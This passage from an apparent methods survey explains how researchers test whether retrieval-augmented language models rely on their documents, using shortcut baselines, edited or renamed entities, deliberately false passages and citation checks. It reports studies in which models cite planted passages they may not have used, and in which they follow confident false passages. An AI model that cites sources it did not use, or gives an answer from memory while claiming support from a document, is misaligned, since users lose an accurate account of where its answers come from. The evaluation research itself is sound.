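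Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can pass these tests and still contain an easy shortcut. In an artificial version of the premise-and-hypothesis task, they added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words gave away the correct label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
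|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. A classifier given only the premise or only the hypothesis can't use the code, but one given both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

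Feng and colleagues then found a milder version of the problem in SNLI, the dataset of crowd-written hypotheses. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 70.1 percent with the hypothesis alone and 74.6 percent with the last noun of the premise added. In one test item, that noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The word "camera" wouldn't help a person judge the hypothesis, but people smile at cameras in many training examples, and the classifier correctly chose "contradicts".

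They report that the classifier with the extra noun solved 15 percent of the "hard" examples, those that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. This figure seems to be the rise of 4.5 points divided by the 29.9 percent of examples that the hypothesis-only classifier missed. If so, it counts gains minus losses, as the context gain does, so the classifier with the extra noun may have solved more than 15 percent of the hard examples and got some easy ones wrong. Some of the changes may also have come from training a second classifier.

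In RAG, a model that answers correctly only with the gold document may still not have understood it. Suppose a question asks which band headlined a halftime show, and the gold document names only one band. A model that doesn't know the answer fails closed-book, and fails again with distractors if none of them names the right band. With the gold document, it can give the only band name it sees without working out who headlined. The context gain is large and there is no answer leak. The model relied on the document, since a different name there would have changed its answer, but it didn't use the statement that the band headlined. The shortcut would fail if the gold document named several bands.

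The full run can contain a shortcut that the other three runs would not reveal, because only the full run includes both the gold document and distractors. If the gold document comes from an encyclopedia and all the distractors come from web forums, a model may pick out the gold document by its style. Taking the distractors from the same kind of source as the gold document removes this clue.

Filtering out questions that models can answer closed-book has the same limitation, because it removes only the shortcuts that work without documents. Feng and colleagues point to SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected answer options to defeat classifiers that saw part of the input or used simple patterns. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved it easily. They argue that such filtering may make a dataset only just hard enough to defeat the classifiers used for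 filtering.

### When a model does not take the shortcut

A high closed-book score does not prove that a model ignores the documents when it has them. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger tested the same inference with premises in place of documents. Their RoBERTa-based classifier scored 91 percent on SNLI with both premise and hypothesis, and a version trained on hypotheses alone scored 70 percent. The hypotheses clearly offered a shortcut, and Srikanth and Rudinger wanted to know whether the first classifier used it.

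They chose examples that simpler models had got right, which is usually a sign of a shortcut, and rewrote the premise by hand to change the correct label. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A classifier that looked only at the hypothesis would give the same label both times.

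Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI examples in this way, 50 for each possible change of label. The classifier got about 73 percent of them right, and about 75 percent of another 300 examples from a related task, so it must often have used the premise. But the second half of their title goes too far, because accuracy was only 42 percent when the correct label changed from "neither" to "follows". In the text, they more carefully call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". A high score is a reason to run a different experiment to check whether a model ignores part of its input.

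Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran that experiment on ten datasets in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, and the results varied by dataset and model. They replaced one part of the input with the same part of another example, such as a premise about other people and events. A model that had said the hypothesis followed from or contradicted the original premise should then change its answer.

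On MNLI, a large dataset of premises and hypotheses, models given only the hypothesis scored up to 61.7 percent, compared with 35.4 percent for always choosing the most common label. Models trained on both sentences changed their answers only 47 to 82 percent of the time when the premise changed, so they did use the shortcut to some extent. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, a partial-input test also revealed a strong shortcut, but models trained on the full input changed their answers at least 97 percent of the time when given the wrong passage.

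Elazar and colleagues also considered deleting part of the input and giving the rest to the full-input model, which is essentially what a closed-book run does today. They rejected this for their purpose, since a model may behave differently just because the shortened input is unlike its training data. Current language models often get questions without documents, so a closed-book prompt is less unusual for them. Even so, what a model does in a closed-book run may differ from what it does in the full run.

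Their method is closer to a distractor-only run with random documents, and both have the same weakness. A model could change its answer because the two texts share few words, without understanding either. Similarly, a model that abstains when given irrelevant documents may have detected only that they are about something else.

They found a real counterpart to the two invented models when they trained T5-large on MNLI twice, the second time with mismatched pairs added to the training data. Both versions scored 89.3 percent on the ordinary test, but replacing the premise changed the first version's answer 71.5 percent of the time and the second's 99.7 percent.

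## What do altered documents reveal that missing ones do not?

Suppose a model answers "Coldplay" to the Super Bowl 50 question both with the gold document and without it. The closed-book run can't show whether the model uses the document, but the experimenter can replace "Coldplay" with "Radiohead" in the document and ask again. If the model then answers "Radiohead", the document caused the answer, because the model wouldn't have given that answer from memory.

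So a model can rely on a document it doesn't need, which matters when the document is wrong or newer than the model's training. An edit would also distinguish the two invented models that scored identically in every run. On familiar questions, the one that reads first would switch to the new name, and the one that recalls first would not.

Suppose the edited document states that Radiohead headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. There are several possible outcomes:

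| Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Radiohead" | The model took the answer from the document |
| "Coldplay" | The model answered from memory, having ignored the document or read it and rejected it |
| "Beyoncé" | The model used the document but misread it |
| "Maroon 5" | The answer came from neither source |
| Abstains, or points out that the document seems wrong | The model probably noticed the conflict |

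If the model answers "Radiohead", the name in the altered document, that is strong evidence that it relied on the document, while "Coldplay" is only weak evidence that it did not. An answer that points out the conflict, such as "The document says Radiohead, but it was Coldplay", needs its own category because a string match finds both names.

A model could still answer "Radiohead" by copying the only band name in the document. A stricter edit would swap two names from the original document, making Beyoncé the headliner and Coldplay her guests. The document then contains the same names as the original, so only a model that works out who headlined will reliably change its answer to "Beyoncé".

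### Changing only the answer

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, applied this kind of entity substitution to document-based question answering. For questions whose answer was a name, date or number, they replaced every mention of that answer in the gold document. In one altered document, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917, but the model still answers "Germany".

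The method also keeps search quality from affecting the result. *FIDES* (2026) explains that the passage is fixed, so the search system can't be the reason the model fails to follow it.

Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original document. They then counted how often it gave the original answer (p_o), the substitute (p_s) or something else after the edit. Their summary figure is the memorization ratio:

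M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29 percent. But a model that gives the original twice, the substitute 5 times and something else 93 times has the same ratio, so readers need all three counts to tell the two models apart.

The tests used versions of T5, which are now mainly of historical interest. A version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases. A version trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75 percent. Adding altered documents to the training data cut the memorization ratio from 27.1 to 1.9 percent on test questions whose answers also appeared in that data.

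Some answers change just because the text has changed. As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". The model gave neither name at least 15 percent of the time, though in many of those cases it used another form of the right name. The edits also damaged some documents. People found the intended answer in 82 percent of a sample with substituted answers, compared with 91 percent of the originals, so even a careful reader would miss some of the substituted answers.

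A low memorization ratio may mean that the model favors the document over its memory, or that it has no memorized answer, a problem that *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also points out. Answering correctly with the original document doesn't show that the model could have answered without it. A closed-book run distinguishes these cases by identifying the questions that the model can answer from memory.

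With several documents, the experimenter also has to change every copy of the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models favoured the original answer when only some of the passages were altered. Even with all of them altered, memorization remained at 2 to 15 percent.

In *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), the researchers instead make two copies of a passage, each with a different invented value for one fact, and ask the same question about both. One copy might name a made-up band called the Velmor Five and the other the Tarn Owls. The model's memory gives it no reason to prefer either name, so if its answer changes with the copy, it must be using the document. The paper tests a method that stores each document in a small set of added weights, but the same comparison would work with documents in a prompt.

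### Renaming everything

Changing only the answer in a document tests whether the model follows the document or its memory when the two conflict. Renaming all the entities, as SeedRG does, is meant to make memory useless, so this design measures how well the model reads without it.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used the second design for 2,391 questions, 797 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced each entity with the same invented one wherever it appeared in the dataset, so that no other document would reveal the original. Each question then got three sets of five documents, or 7,173 test items in all:

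- **Answer:** the gold document and four distractors.
- **Refuse:** five distractors.
- **Conflict:** the gold document, a copy of it with a different answer, and three distractors.

The first two sets correspond to the full run and the distractor-only run. The third tests whether a model detects conflicts between its documents, which none of the four usual runs measures. Averaged over four prompts, gpt-oss-20b correctly declined to answer 94 percent of the Refuse items but detected only 58 percent of the conflicts.

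Huq and colleagues also ran the questions without documents to check that the renaming had worked. The 16 models scored between 0.24 and 0.36, and Huq and colleagues take this as confirmation that models could not recover the answers from memory. The scores are weak evidence of that. A third of the answers can't have matched invented names by chance, so the score seems to be accuracy at choosing among the three labels. Without documents, the three versions of a question become the same prompt. The models were set to give the same reply to the same prompt every time, so a reply that fits one of the labels is right for one version in three, whatever the model remembers. Fourteen of the 16 models scored 0.32 or 0.33, as this explanation predicts. Counting how often the replies contained the invented answer would test the renaming directly, and the result should be close to zero.

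In the main experiment, a simple classifier learned to identify the type of document set from a model's internal activity. For OLMo-3.1-32B, the classifier was right 90 percent of the time, while the model was right at most 67 percent of the time when prompted. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information about its documents that its answer doesn't show. This is another reason why the answer "Coldplay" doesn't prove that the model ignored the document.

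A more careful renaming experiment helps explain the large falls in accuracy with SeedRG. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made ten fictitious versions of the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions per article. Written rules kept the numbers and dates consistent, and 15 people checked the material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7 percent on the real articles and 92.3 percent on the fictitious ones. Across nine models, the drop ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points.

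Most of the SeedRG losses with the gold documents were much larger, up to 41 points. The questions and models differ, but the comparison suggests that unfamiliar names alone lower a model's score only slightly, and that many of the SeedRG losses came from flawed or harder items. Tighidet and colleagues report that people had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs drafted by an AI agent.

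They also examined the models' wrong answers. On reasoning questions about the fictitious articles, only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of these matched the answer from the real article. The models rarely gave a remembered answer instead of reading, but memory seems to have made the real articles easier to work with. A closed-book run can't detect this help, because it happens only when the document is present.

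### Questions the model already gets right

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) first tested two models closed-book on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Only correctly answered questions counted in the next step, where each model got three passages. The clean passages came from a Wikipedia search that used both the question and the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false ones, under instructions to contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopedic tone.

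The override rate is the share of known questions that a model then got wrong. The table adds the number of questions that each rate implies. (The rates for Llama fit 48 questions, not 49.)

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 clean | 37.8% (28) | 41.7% (20) |
| 2 clean, 1 false | 41.9% (31) | 47.9% (23) |
| 1 clean, 2 false | 45.9% (34) | 58.3% (28) |
| 3 false | 56.8% (42) | 56.3% (27) |

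In the last row, both models lost more than half of their correct answers, but false documents don't explain all of that loss, because the models also lost about 40 percent with clean passages. With three false passages instead of clean ones, GPT-4o answered 14 fewer questions correctly and Llama 7 fewer. Llama's drop could be chance. For example, if 12 questions went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the p-value would be 0.14.

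Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages were sometimes noisy or incomplete. Many of the errors made with clean passages may also have been abstentions. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three clean ones. Since no average can exceed 2, the wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged about 0.4 or less, so at least 59 percent of them were hedged. By the same reasoning, at least 59 percent of the wrong answers with false passages were definite. This shift from hedged to definite errors is better evidence that the false passages misled the models than the modest rise in the override rate.

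The override rate also counts all wrong answers, even those that don't match the false claim. Checking each wrong answer against the passages would show how many came from the documents.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports a larger effect, and its correct passages seem to have been more useful. Qwen2.5-7B scored 94.0 percent with correct passages and 28.5 percent with wrong ones on single-step questions that it could answer closed-book. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.0 and 48.5 percent. Because errors were so rare with correct passages, the false content is a much more likely cause of most of the errors with wrong ones.

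### Citations that fit an answer

An edit can also test whether a citation reflects where an answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, whose definition of a faithful citation includes reliance, tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to cite its documents. They used 1,444 Natural Questions items with five retrieved passages each, and proceeded as follows:

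1. The model answers and cites its passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy the cited phrase to the end of another document. In this case they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers again with the edited document in its prompt.
4. If the same phrase comes back, the researchers check whether the model now cites the edited document for it.

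Command-R+ did cite the Nixon passage as a source for Carl Weathers. The results depended heavily on the kind of document that received the phrase:

| Edited document | Cases | Phrase came back | Edited document cited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

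The abstract's figure, "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", is the share of the 476 cases in the second row in which a planted phrase attracted a citation. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues discarded the cases in which the phrase didn't reappear, since there was no matching statement to compare. As a share of all 702 cases, the figure would be 39 percent.

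The experiment is good evidence that Command-R+ sometimes cites a document just because it contains the right words. It is weaker evidence of post-rationalization, in which the model answers from memory and then looks for a source. The original passages about *Rocky* were usually still in the prompt, so the model could have read the answer there and then cited every passage that mentioned Carl Weathers. The higher citation rates for related documents are also easier to excuse, because a passage about the film that ends with "Carl Weathers" may look like real support. It would help to know how often the model cites the same documents on a second attempt without the edits.

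Wallat and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that they tested only one model and assumed that the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

Changing the cited passages would test post-rationalization more directly. Suppose every passage that names Carl Weathers now names another actor. If the model still answers "Carl Weathers" and cites one of those passages, the answer came from memory and the citation is false. If it gives the new name, it took the answer from the passages. Wallat and colleagues left this kind of test for later work because they thought it would require a better understanding of the model's internal process. It does if the model keeps its answer but drops the citation, since it may have fallen back on memory, but the other two outcomes are easier to interpret.

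### Models with little to remember

One can also change what the model knows instead of changing the document. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text in which a program had replaced names with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each model had an ordinary counterpart of the same design, trained on the same text with the names left in. They then trained both further for each benchmark. The table gives percent accuracy for two pairs of models on SQuAD and on LAMA, a test of simple facts.

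| Model and test | Closed-book: ordinary | Closed-book: knowledgeless | With document: ordinary | With document: knowledgeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3B, SQuAD | 39.7 | 1.9 | 50.5 | 53.9 |
| LLaMA-3B, LAMA | 40.3 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| SmolLM-1.7B, SQuAD | 27.5 | 1.9 | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| SmolLM-1.7B, LAMA | 33.8 | 3.7 | 38.9 | 45.6 |

(The LLaMA models learned from 2.5 billion tokens of text, mostly Wikipedia, and the SmolLM models from 20 billion tokens of more varied text.)

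On SQuAD, the context gain is 10.8 points for the ordinary LLaMA model and 52.0 for the knowledgeless one, although their scores with the document differ by only 3.4 points. Nearly all of the difference in context gain comes from their closed-book scores, so someone who saw only the gains might conclude that the knowledgeless model reads almost five times as well.

The knowledgeless model's score is also easier to interpret. At most 1.9 of its 53.9 points can come from questions that it also gets right closed-book, so almost all of its correct answers needed the document. For the ordinary model, up to 39.7 points could come from such questions.

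The low closed-book scores confirm that the whole system can't answer from memory, but they don't show how little the model learned. Cohen and colleagues also replace the names in the questions, so the model has to say where PERSON1 was born without knowing who PERSON1 is, and stored knowledge wouldn't help much. The program that replaces names also missed an estimated 10 to 13 percent of them in the training text and deliberately left numbers and dates unchanged.

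Placeholders may also make reading easier, because a long or unusual name becomes a single familiar token. So the knowledgeless models' small lead when given documents doesn't prove that forgetting facts makes a model read better. One could check this by putting placeholders in the ordinary twin's documents too, after briefly training the twin on that format.

When a keyword search supplied the passages, knowledgeless SmolLM-1.7B scored 44.9 percent on Natural Questions and its ordinary counterpart scored 35.7 percent, with both trained on 10 billion tokens. The knowledgeless model also abstained more often, on 19 percent of questions compared with 11. When the search had missed the gold passage, its F1 was still 62.7, compared with 54.3 for the ordinary model. It could have recalled hardly any of the answers, so the other passages must have contained answers or useful clues, or the questions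 were easy to guess. This suggests that testing such a model with only distractors would also help reveal answer leaks.

### When a model should not follow the document

Rejecting an edited document can be reasonable. Longpre and colleagues made some of their edits deliberately absurd, including one that has the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the model kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions like those in its training data. A person who knew the answer would do the same. Anyone who knows some history could easily reject even the Taiwan example. To measure reliance, an experimenter therefore needs plausible substitutes, such as a band that might have played the Super Bowl.

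Following a plausible false document isn't always desirable either, and *Resisting Contextual Interference* trains models not to do it. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's score with wrong passages rose from 28.5 to 66.0 percent on the single-step questions it could answer closed-book. It still used documents: with correct passages, it scored 97.8 percent on questions it could answer from memory and 73.1 percent on questions it could not. A test that used only edited documents about familiar facts would have suggested that this model often ignores its documents.

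Whether a model should follow the supplied documents depends on the task. If a company's assistant must answer from the current handbook, it should follow the handbook even where it differs from what the model learned in training. If the documents come from an open web search, some scepticism is useful. The prompt should specify which behaviour is wanted, because a model told to choose the most reliable information, as in Yigit-Sert's experiment, can reject a passage and still be following its instructions.

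The hardest problem is that altering a document may change how a model uses it. A model might normally answer from memory and read the document closely only when it contradicts that memory. It would answer "Radiohead" from the edited document, even though it would have answered "Coldplay" from memory if given the original.

Some evidence suggests that models behave unusually when a document conflicts with what they remember. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the entities in an article with fictitious ones, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered. A mixture of real and invented facts was therefore harder than an entirely invented article. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. Some heads seemed to promote the document's answer and others the remembered one,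 but they could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

Experimenters can vary how much the altered document differs from the original. If the original gives a stadium's capacity as 68,500, they could change it to 68,400, then 65,000, then 20,000. A model that gives the new figure every time, even after the smallest change, is probably reading the original document too. If it gives the new figure after large changes but answers "68,500" after small ones, it may be using the document only when the contradiction is obvious.
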